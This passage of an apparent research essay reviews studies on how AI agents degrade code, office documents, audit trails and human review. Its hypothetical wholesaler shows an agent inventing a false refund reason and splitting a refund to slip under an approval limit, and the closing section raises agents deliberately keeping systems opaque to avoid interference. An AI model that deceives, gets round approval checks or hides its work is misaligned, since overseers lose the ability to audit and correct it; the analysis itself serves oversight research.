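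Some metrics, however, do match experience. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier research on CodeHealth, a score that the company CodeScene calculates from more than 25 code smells. Code with worse scores had more defects, cost more to maintain and took newcomers longer to learn. Borg works for CodeScene, but the findings are plausible, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss untidy code as a cosmetic problem.

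The same researchers ran a more direct test, a controlled trial with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the results at random and extended it without AI.

In the first phase of the trial, developers with AI finished in about 31 percent less time than those without it. The second group, who received this code, worked about equally fast whether or not AI had helped to write it, and the quality of their own code did not differ significantly either. CodeHealth scores may have been slightly better when the original author used AI regularly. The developers with AI therefore seem to have saved time without leaving extra work for the next person, although the trial could have missed a small effect in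 either direction.

Borg and colleagues ran the trial in late 2024, before coding agents became common. The first participants used assistants that suggested code or answered questions, so they still had to put the program together themselves. Someone who gives an agent a goal and approves the result may produce code that is much harder or much easier to follow.

The trial also cannot show how much understanding a team loses when it delegates. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so their results did not depend on whether the original developers understood it. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test the people who delegated the work and ask them to explain the program as well as extend it, because a developer can add a feature to one part of a program without being able to say what the rest does.

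The table shows how each study with results bears on the three problems.

| Study | Untidy code | Harder for agents to change | Harder for people to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Measured only as a possible cause of failure | Yes for three of four models | Not tested |
| Orlanski and colleagues | About twice as untidy as human projects, much less with instructions | Agents often failed, but the cause is unclear | Not tested |
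| He and colleagues | More complex, mostly because there was more code | Not tested | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Slightly more code smells removed than added | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sawada and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | People changed agents' files less, for unknown reasons |
| Borg and colleagues | No significant difference | Not tested | No significant difference in working time, before agents |

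Patel and colleagues considered having people do the second task on agents' code, which would have filled the most important gap. They decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers, whose familiarity with each project would have been hard to control. Running a model on another task is far cheaper than paying a professional to do it, which probably explains much of the imbalance in the table.

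### Older models

Newer models have replaced all of the ones in these experiments. Patel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The newest models that Orlanski and colleagues tested were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Cursor study ended in August 2025, and the files in the upkeep study date from July 2025 or earlier. Coppola and colleagues have not finished their study, but one of its three models, Kimi K2.5, already has a successor, which is included in the *SlopCodeBench* results.

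Newer models are better at finishing tasks, but their code isn't always tidier. Without special instructions, average erosion fell from 73 percent for GPT 5.2 Codex to 64 percent for GPT 5.3 Codex, 51 percent for GPT 5.4 and 49 percent for GPT 5.5. It rose from 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 75 percent for Opus 4.6 and 76 percent for Opus 4.7. Both companies' models got better at programming over the same months, so tidiness seems to depend on how a developer trains and instructs a model and on how capable the model is.

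## Documents and workflows: silent errors and missing trails

Programmers can run tests after every change to their code, but nobody has such tests for a staff manual. If the wholesaler's agent drops a condition while editing the page on payment terms, the page still reads well, and nobody notices the loss until someone needs the condition. Agents have also begun to write the records that offices depend on to show who approved what.

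### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the damage that builds up when people delegate one edit after another without checking the results. They built DELEGATE-52, a collection of 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

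Checking the edits by hand would take an expert in every field, so the researchers chose tasks that a second instruction can reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger. When an edit would normally destroy information, such as the order of a report's sections, the researchers instruct the model to save that information in an extra file.

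A program written for each field then compares the result with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40 percent of the score each, and the tips for 20 percent. A model loses a lot for changing 200 grams of butter to 800, and nothing for writing 0.2 kilograms instead. The score after k edits is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝₙ), with n = k/2

where s is the original document and ŝₙ is the document after n round trips, each consisting of an edit and its reversal. The function sim gives a number between 0 and 1, and 1 means that all the content survived. These are the scores of the three best models as percentages:

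| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three models lost an average of about 25 percent after 20 edits, compared with about 50 percent across all 19 models in the experiment. The score gives some content more weight than the rest, so a 25 percent loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

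Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98 percent, the threshold Laban and colleagues set for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. So if an agent has maintained a company's software for a year without trouble, that is little evidence of how it will handle the company's manual.

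The models in the main experiment had no tools and had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with a basic harness, software that let them read files, write them and run code. In principle, the models could then change one line and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with the harness, by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. The models often still wrote out whole files, and they had to process two to five times as much text. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

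### Few errors, but severe ones

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3 percent after its first round trip. If every round trip had preserved that same share of what remained, ten would have left 0.943¹⁰, or 55.6 percent, but the model kept 71.5 percent. It lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth.

Very different patterns of loss can produce an average of about 94 percent. Every document might lose 6 percent of its content, or 14 documents in 100 might lose 40 percent each while the other 86 come back intact. If the same few kinds of document keep failing, the average falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the other kinds lose less.

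The individual runs look much more like the second case. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document's score dropped by at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures caused 81 percent of GPT 5.4's total loss. In the first round trip, 13.9 percent of its runs had a critical failure, and by the tenth, 55.2 percent had had at least one. If every run had faced the same 13.9 percent risk in each round trip, about 78 percent would have had one by then, so the risk was evidently concentrated in certain documents and tasks.

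Repetition also explains some of the slowdown. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the models did some of them twice. In a separate experiment on one environment per field, GPT 5.4 kept about 87 percent when it repeated a single task ten times, but only 67 percent when the tasks varied. The gap between 55.6 and 71.5 percent is therefore only weak evidence that errors are few and severe, and the main evidence is the counts from individual runs.

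A manager who tries out an agent before trusting it can miss errors of this kind. GPT 5.4 got through the first round trip without a critical failure in 86 percent of runs, so a trial on one document would usually have gone well. But nearly half of those runs had a critical failure later.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to see. In the two weakest models, missing content made up 70 to 73 percent of the damage, and a reader may notice that a document has shrunk. In Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, it made up only 22 to 27 percent, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A second AI model may also miss these errors. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to judge how well edited documents matched the originals. When a document and its original were similar in length, the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the field-specific scores, and AI judges tended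 to rate damaged documents too highly.

Few offices would have an agent undo every edit it makes, and an employee who opened the document between sessions might have caught some of the damage. But many office documents are longer than those in the test. In five fields where the researchers varied the length, GPT 5.4 kept 91 percent of the content after 20 edits in documents of about 1,000 tokens, and 60 percent in documents ten times as long. The method also doesn't show whether an error came from the edit or its reversal, and a poor edit can get full marks if it is easy to reverse. In about one step in six, models carried out only part of the instruction, which probably inflated some scores.

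Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification by the same researchers published after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure whether a model finishes its task or satisfies its user. It puts the loss for strong models at 19 to 34 percent, and for Python at less than 1 percent on average. It also warns against treating the study's simple harness as representative of commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. This is a fair correction for anyone who read the paper as a verdict on all office AI. But Microsoft sells such systems, and the clarification gives no figures for how much damage they prevent.

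### Newer models and better tools

Later studies have tested newer models and better harnesses, but on different tasks, so their scores cannot be compared with those above. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program inspected each finished file to see whether the agent had made the requested change and left protected content alone. Its verdicts matched a human expert's in 122 of 128 sampled cases.

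The results depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8 percent of the tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document tools. In Codex, where it could write and run its own programs and had written guidance on each file type, it passed 67.1 percent. Without the guidance it still passed 64.8 percent, so most of the gain came from being able to program. DELEGATE-52 showed no such benefit, possibly because its documents were plain text and its tasks mostly required careful reading, whereas an agent that edits an Excel file has to deal with formulas, styles and hidden sheets.

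Agents still struggled with complicated work. Averaged over the harnesses, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 72.5 percent on single edits to 23.7 percent on tasks that drew on several documents. Across all models, Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits and the lowest, 5.8 percent, on longer jobs within one document. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between cells, which let one mistake spread through a workbook. In many failed runs, the agent produced a file that looked right but had a fixed number in place of a formula.

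*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) found similar trouble with a newer model. It tested three products, including a version of Codex labelled gpt-6-sol, on 170 Office tasks. Codex met every requirement on 42 of the 50 easy tasks, 44 of the 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones. Each hard task involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. Codex still returned valid files for 49 of them, so someone who only opened the files would have seen nothing wrong.

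The zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because an agent failed a task if it missed one of many requirements. The automatic checks may also have rejected acceptable alternatives, and nobody had reviewed the agents' files to find out. On the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested changes but failed eight times, each time because a hidden worksheet had become visible. This matters if the sheet contains salaries, though not if it only lists country names.

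Some of the other failures would trouble an auditor more. According to its operator, a product called WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with the formula's current result. The figure was correct that day, but it would no longer change with the data, and a reader could no longer see where it came from. In another task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and left out the condition that a proper invoice had to come first. The new sentence was clear, but a clerk could not have seen from it that a condition was missing.

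Checking a model's work helps in some cases. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) had models write clinical notes on 250 patient visits. An automatic check accepted 74.8 percent of a leading model's first drafts, and 98.4 percent after the model had revised the rejected ones. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the model kept revising its drafts to pass the same check that measured success. *What to Format and How* (2026) found almost no benefit when models checked their own formatting, because they marked correct work as faulty and changed it. Repeating failed commands helped a little.

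Limiting what an agent can change may be more effective. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent edit only a small marked part of a manuscript. The system keeps the edit if the document still compiles and its numbers match the evidence, and otherwise restores the previous version. In a stress test with planted faults, this protected the rest of the manuscript every time, while rewriting whole sections never did. The paper leaves open whether the method would work as well for contracts, where no program can confirm that a clause still means what the parties agreed.

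### One refund, four agents

Documents are also evidence of decisions. Suppose the wholesaler handles refunds with four agents, which draft, approve, file and summarise. A hotel says it overpaid on three invoices and asks for €2,400 back.

The sales director promised the hotel a discount over the phone. The drafting agent reads the contract and the emails, works out the correct amount owed, and writes a letter that attributes it to a late delivery mentioned in one of the emails. The hotel is happy, but the company's file now contains a false explanation that looks just like a true one.

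Refunds above €2,000 need a manager's approval. The accounting software stores refunds by invoice, so the agent books a separate €800 refund for each of the three invoices, and none reaches the limit. The agent did not intend to avoid the manager, and each entry follows the written rule, but together the entries refund €2,400 without the approval the rule was meant to require.

Even if the case reaches the manager, her approval may not cover what the company eventually sends. She might approve the letter at ten, and another agent might raise the amount to €2,900 at eleven after reading a new email. The log would then contain an approval followed by a payment, and someone would have to compare the two versions to discover that she never agreed to the second. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that ties permission for an edit to a particular version of the document, so that permission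 for an old version doesn't carry over to a new one. Bun's agents had a similar problem when they shared one copy of the code.

A company may let an agent approve routine cases under a manager's account to save her time. The log will then contain her name, the date and the word "approved" whether she studied the case, glanced at it or never saw it. To find out who decided, an auditor would need separate accounts for people and agents, and a record of who authorized the agent and within what limits.

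The filing agent stores the final letter and deletes the drafts, search results and temporary files. OpenAI's team had a similar system, which deleted the logs of each finished task. This is sensible housekeeping, but at the wholesaler the deleted files were the only evidence of which emails the drafting agent had read or missed.

At the end of the month, the summarising agent reports to the finance director that the company paid 37 refunds, all within policy. The 37 include the three payments to the hotel. If next month's agents use the report as background, they will treat €800 refunds to this hotel as normal. An error in a summary can spread this way even if nobody edits the original records again.

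Keeping more logs would fix only some of this. A log of the agents' actions can show that the drafting agent opened a certain email at 9:42, but not that the late delivery was the real reason for the refund, because the agent wrote the stated reason itself. To confirm the reason, the auditor needs evidence from outside the workflow, such as the sales director's own note of the phone call.

### Messages between agents

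One task can also involve more agents than the company knows about, because agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the work. In the tasks of *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89 percent of its runs, with about five per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro started them in 12 or 13 percent.

Much of what an auditor would want to know can be lost between the instruction a subagent receives and the answer it returns. The wholesaler's drafting agent might ask a subagent whether the hotel is owed money. The subagent reads forty emails, finds one that could be read either way, chooses the more generous reading and replies "Yes, €2,400". If the company keeps only the drafting agent's log, the auditor will see a confident answer and no record that the email was ambiguous.

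The company could keep every message, label it with the case number, and record which version of each file the subagent had read. A larger company with 300 refunds a month and five subagents per refund would then keep 1,500 instructions and 1,500 answers a month. A program can easily search 3,000 messages, but the auditor has to understand the ones it finds. Even a complete archive would be little use to a human reader if agents come to write to one another in the compressed shorthand that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warned about.

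A company may be able to avoid some of this traffic. *APEX-Accounting* compared two harnesses and found that the models that delegated most did not gain the most from the harness that allowed delegation. Claude Fable 5's score changed by less than a point. The study concluded that heavy delegation reflected a model's preference and did not improve its results. The comparison did not directly test a ban on subagents, but it suggests that the wholesaler could try one and get a shorter trail with little loss in performance.

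### The Post Office and Horizon

The Horizon scandal at the British Post Office shows how much harm an institution can do when it trusts records it cannot properly audit. Horizon was conventional accounting software developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu, and the scandal involved no AI agents.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches and regularly compared their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If they had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

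Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the delivery four times. Her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches over the previous five years.

A subpostmaster could print reports for her own branch but could not see Fujitsu's list of known errors or its full record of transactions. Even the Post Office had to request the detailed records from Fujitsu, and its contract covered only a limited number of requests each year. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this for years, until the High Court established it in December 2019. The court also found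 that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust".

The law made an independent check harder still. From 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Defendants therefore had to find the fault themselves, although they had the least access to the system. Civil courts could be just as harsh. Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay about £26,000, and he also became liable for some £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

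Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. According to the report, at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

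Much of the evidence did exist. When the subpostmasters got to court as a group, experts could identify bugs from Fujitsu's own error records, some of them more than fifteen years old. Until then, the subpostmasters had lacked an independent person with access to those records, the money to study them and the standing to be believed. An organisation could keep perfect logs of its agents' work and still repeat the Post Office's mistake if people accused on the basis of those logs cannot examine them.

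Agents could also leave less evidence than Horizon did. If one of the wholesaler's refunds turns out to be fraudulent, the log will list the manager as the approver, because the approving agent used her account. To clear herself, she would need the messages between the agents and the version of the letter that existed at the time of approval, but the filing agent may have deleted both.

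## Human reviewers: capacity, skill and deference

The manager who approves the wholesaler's refunds and the colleague who approves the agent's pull requests may not understand what they are approving. They may lack the time to study each case, may no longer know enough to judge it, or may trust the agent too much to look closely. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a second reviewer helps if the first is short of time, but not if both defer to the agent.

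### How fast understanding can run out

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what happens when code changes faster than people can study it. Suppose a codebase has a fixed size of L lines. An agent changes g lines a day, spread evenly over the code, and people lose their understanding of every line it changes. They also come to understand c new lines a day. If they currently understand a share u of the code, they lose g × u lines of understanding a day and gain c. When c is smaller than g, the share settles where the two are equal, at u = c/g. Starting from full understanding, the share after t days is

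u(t) = c/g + (1 − c/g) × e^(−t/T), with T = L/g

The time constant T is the number of days the agent needs to change as many lines as the codebase contains.

If an agent changes 10,000 lines a day in a codebase of 500,000 lines, and people come to understand 2,000 lines a day, T is 50 days. Reading 2,000 lines would take one person nearly a full day at the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier for Bun. People would understand 49 percent of the code after 50 days and 31 percent after 100, and the share would gradually approach 20 percent. In a codebase ten times as large, the share would approach the same 20 percent, but the decline would take ten times as long. To keep the share above 20 percent in the long run, the company would have to slow the agent down or help people understand more lines a day.

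The model leaves out abstraction. An engineer who knows that every business area has the same six layers, as in OpenAI's repository, can predict a lot about code she has never read. The model also leaves out AI explanations, which could raise c if they are accurate, and forgetting and staff departures, which lower the share.

Some code also matters more than the rest, and changes are rarely spread evenly. If the agent made all its changes within one tenth of the codebase, people would still understand 92 percent of the whole in the long run. But if that tenth calculates the invoices, they would understand only a fifth of the code that matters most.

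### Reviewing twice as much

The best evidence on capacity comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers link about a 1.5-fold increase in pull requests to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

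The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

These figures imply that reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before but still fell behind, since the number without any human comment quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting doubled.

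This is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews drew more comments after firms adopted agents, although the two results seem to conflict. He and colleagues also found that a pull request labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than a similar one by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers can examine AI-written changes more closely and still comment on a shrinking share of all changes.

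Reviewers in open-source projects are under similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. People kept reviewing about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 54 percent on those pull requests and by 64 percent on those with traces of AI. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code nearly tripled. Reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Fewer comments per line need not mean less care if the added code is repetitive.

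Some alarming figures on how little agent code gets reviewed reflect the projects more than the agents, because many projects reviewed little to begin with. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from agents on GitHub and found that 61 percent received no review at all. Of those that did, 59 percent were reviewed only by AI. But in repositories that also had human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each kind.

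People did comment less on agents' work in those repositories, leaving about 43 ordinary review comments per hundred pull requests, compared with 74 on people's work. Both counts include remarks such as "thanks". About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check. A reviewer who writes such an instruction is taking part but may not have judged the code.

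Projects usually take longer to accept code from someone who has written little of the codebase. This is a useful precaution, but they may also relax it when people work with an AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found the usual pattern for work that people did alone. When a person and an AI worked together, however, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster than core members did. Most of these joint changes closed without an explicit review.

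### What a stable revert rate shows

At the company where output doubled, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One explanation is that the code was as good as before and the reviews people stopped doing had caught few problems. Another is that the code got worse while people became less likely to notice.

Suppose 4 in every 100 changes contain a serious mistake, and the team finds and reverts half of these mistakes, making 2 reverts per 100 changes. If the number of mistakes doubles and the team finds only a quarter of them, it still makes 2 reverts. Reverts could also stay rare because agents make faulty changes so easy to repair that nobody bothers to undo them.

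He and colleagues also found that, after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers had no records of which bugs were fixed, so the extra fixes may have addressed old problems or new ones. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects and maintainability problems.

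That seems right. A change that crashes the product or overcharges every customer gets noticed no matter who reviewed it, so the stable rate is good evidence against a surge in obvious failures, but weak evidence about mistakes that only a careful reader would find, such as losing the reason for the hospitals' ten extra days. To tell the explanations apart, the company could ask experienced engineers to study random samples of merged changes from before and after the target, spend the same time on each change, and count the serious mistakes.

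### What people learn when AI writes the code

People learn to judge code partly by writing and debugging it, which is the work they now hand over to agents. Without that practice, reviewers may not get fast enough to keep up. If their skill declines, they understand fewer lines a day, so c in the model falls while g rises.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

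The group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper reports the gap as 4.15 points, or 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing a single question to the AI.

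The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
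| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more eager to learn. Still, it is encouraging that two people let the AI write the code and scored 86 percent while taking less than five extra minutes.

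The assistant in this trial only answered questions in a chat. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent. Unlike Borg and colleagues' trial of software maintenance, it also tested people on their own programs. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

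Students with the agent built better games in less time, but they did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse, though they still preferred the agent.

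The most recent experiment found a smaller loss. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short function alone and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both functions and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80 percent in the code they had written with AI, and 67 percent in the unfamiliar code.

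With AI, these participants spent about ten minutes less on programming but took about thirty seconds longer when they searched for errors. This was worthwhile for one short function that they had just finished, but ten of them admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self". Someone who reviews an agent's pull request without having guided the work is closer to the third case, in which people missed a third of the errors and took about twice as long to find each one as in the AI-assisted code. People who review a human colleague's code usually haven't guided the work either, but they can ask the colleague about it.

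None of these later experiments repeats Shen and Tamkin's design exactly, and other evidence conflicts with their findings. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while learning did better on later tests than students who could not, and the gain was still there a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of elite competitions. The study was observational, and strong programmers may both use AI differently and improve for other reasons.

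Together, these results suggest that AI weakens learning when people use it to avoid thinking about a problem, and can help when they use it to think the problem through. An employer that counts pull requests encourages the first kind of use. It is still unknown whether experienced reviewers lose skill over years of delegation, because all the experiments were short and most tested people learning something new.

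### Why people defer

Engineers in other industries met these difficulties long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what happened to the operators of chemical plants and aircraft once computers did most of the control work. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who has only watched for months loses the skills needed to take over, and emergencies demand more skill than normal work. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

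Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes made them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can press an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

Bainbridge's most serious irony was that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. If the computer is faster and considers more factors, the operator cannot follow each decision, and can judge only at a "meta-level" whether the results look acceptable. She called this an impossible task. If people must check the details, she argued, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. In the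 model, that would mean holding g down to c.

Code reviewers have an important advantage over pilots, who have seconds to react, because a pull request can usually wait a few days. A company that merges changes faster than people can read them is therefore choosing to do so, although competition may make that choice hard to avoid.

Even reviewers with enough time and skill may defer to an AI because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer at the wholesaler can approve a pull request with one click, but to reject it she has to work out what is wrong and explain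 it.

Convincing evidence can make reviewers more likely to defer to an AI that is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, so seeing the AI's answers helped overall. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

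Those numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so the harder questions may have ended up in the second group. But an agent's pull request also comes with evidence in its favour, including a clear explanation and a list of passing tests. At the wholesaler, a refund would look better supported with a false note about a late delivery than with no note.

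AI can also influence a reviewer without persuading her of anything false. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. An AI reviewer that catches many minor problems may therefore draw people's attention away from serious ones.

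Reviewers do not always defer to AI, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7 percent of cases. The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. These pathologists had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, but people reviewing an agent's code usually have no earlier opinion to compare it with.

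### Reviewing goals and risky parts

Many engineers would reply that people should stop trying to read every line and instead decide what the software is for, study the parts that could do serious harm, and leave the rest to tests and agents. Eleven of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already leaned toward this view, and were more willing to hand over code that was simple, non-critical or easy to check.

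The model supports this reply. If 500 of the agent's 10,000 changed lines a day affect payments, tax, access rights or promises to customers, people who can understand 2,000 lines a day could study all 500 and use their remaining capacity to sample the other 9,500. They would still understand only about a fifth of the codebase, but that fifth would include the part where mistakes do the most harm.

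AI companies are moving towards a more radical version. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a stage at which agents start most other agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception", as cited by Bodkin and colleagues. He placed Anthropic one stage below this and moving towards it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Selective review depends on somebody knowing which changes are risky, but dangerous changes do not always look dangerous. Bun's limit on file names was a single number with a comment beside it, and "grace period, series 7" looked like a harmless setting. If the agent decides which of its own changes people should see and wrongly leaves one out, reviewers have no chance to catch the problem. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review,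 and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

People also need enough skill to review the risky parts well, and they may lose that skill if they never work on the easy parts. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift. The wholesaler's programmers could write one change a week themselves, preferably in the code that calculates invoices. Reviewing goals also takes knowledge, as the finance director's plan to abolish grace periods showed.

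Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find out whether the people in charge still understand their systems. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people could not, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work. The auditors would give little notice, because people might cram for the interview. Nobody has tried this at an AI company yet.

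The arithmetic behind random audits also applies to changes a company has marked as low-risk. If 1 in 20 of these changes is dangerous, a random sample of 90 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one dangerous change. At about 60 lines per change, the sample would be 5,400 lines long. Reviewers who can read 1,500 more lines a day after checking the risky changes would finish it in under four days, but they would still have to recognise any dangerous change they read.

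## Why agents might make systems opaque: side effect, selection or strategy

Reviewers who find code they cannot follow also need to know how it got that way, because the cause determines what would help. The wholesaler's discount table, for example, doesn't record why any customer gets a discount, and it could look the same whether the cause was a side effect, selection or strategy. The opacity would be a side effect of getting the work done if the agent left out the reasons because nobody asked for them. It would be a result of selection if the agent's developer trained it on tasks where only correct results earned a reward, and habits such as recording reasons disappeared, which can happen without anyone wanting it. It would be strategy if the agent had an aim of its own and kept the table opaque because people who understood it would interfere.

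### Readability that nobody pays for

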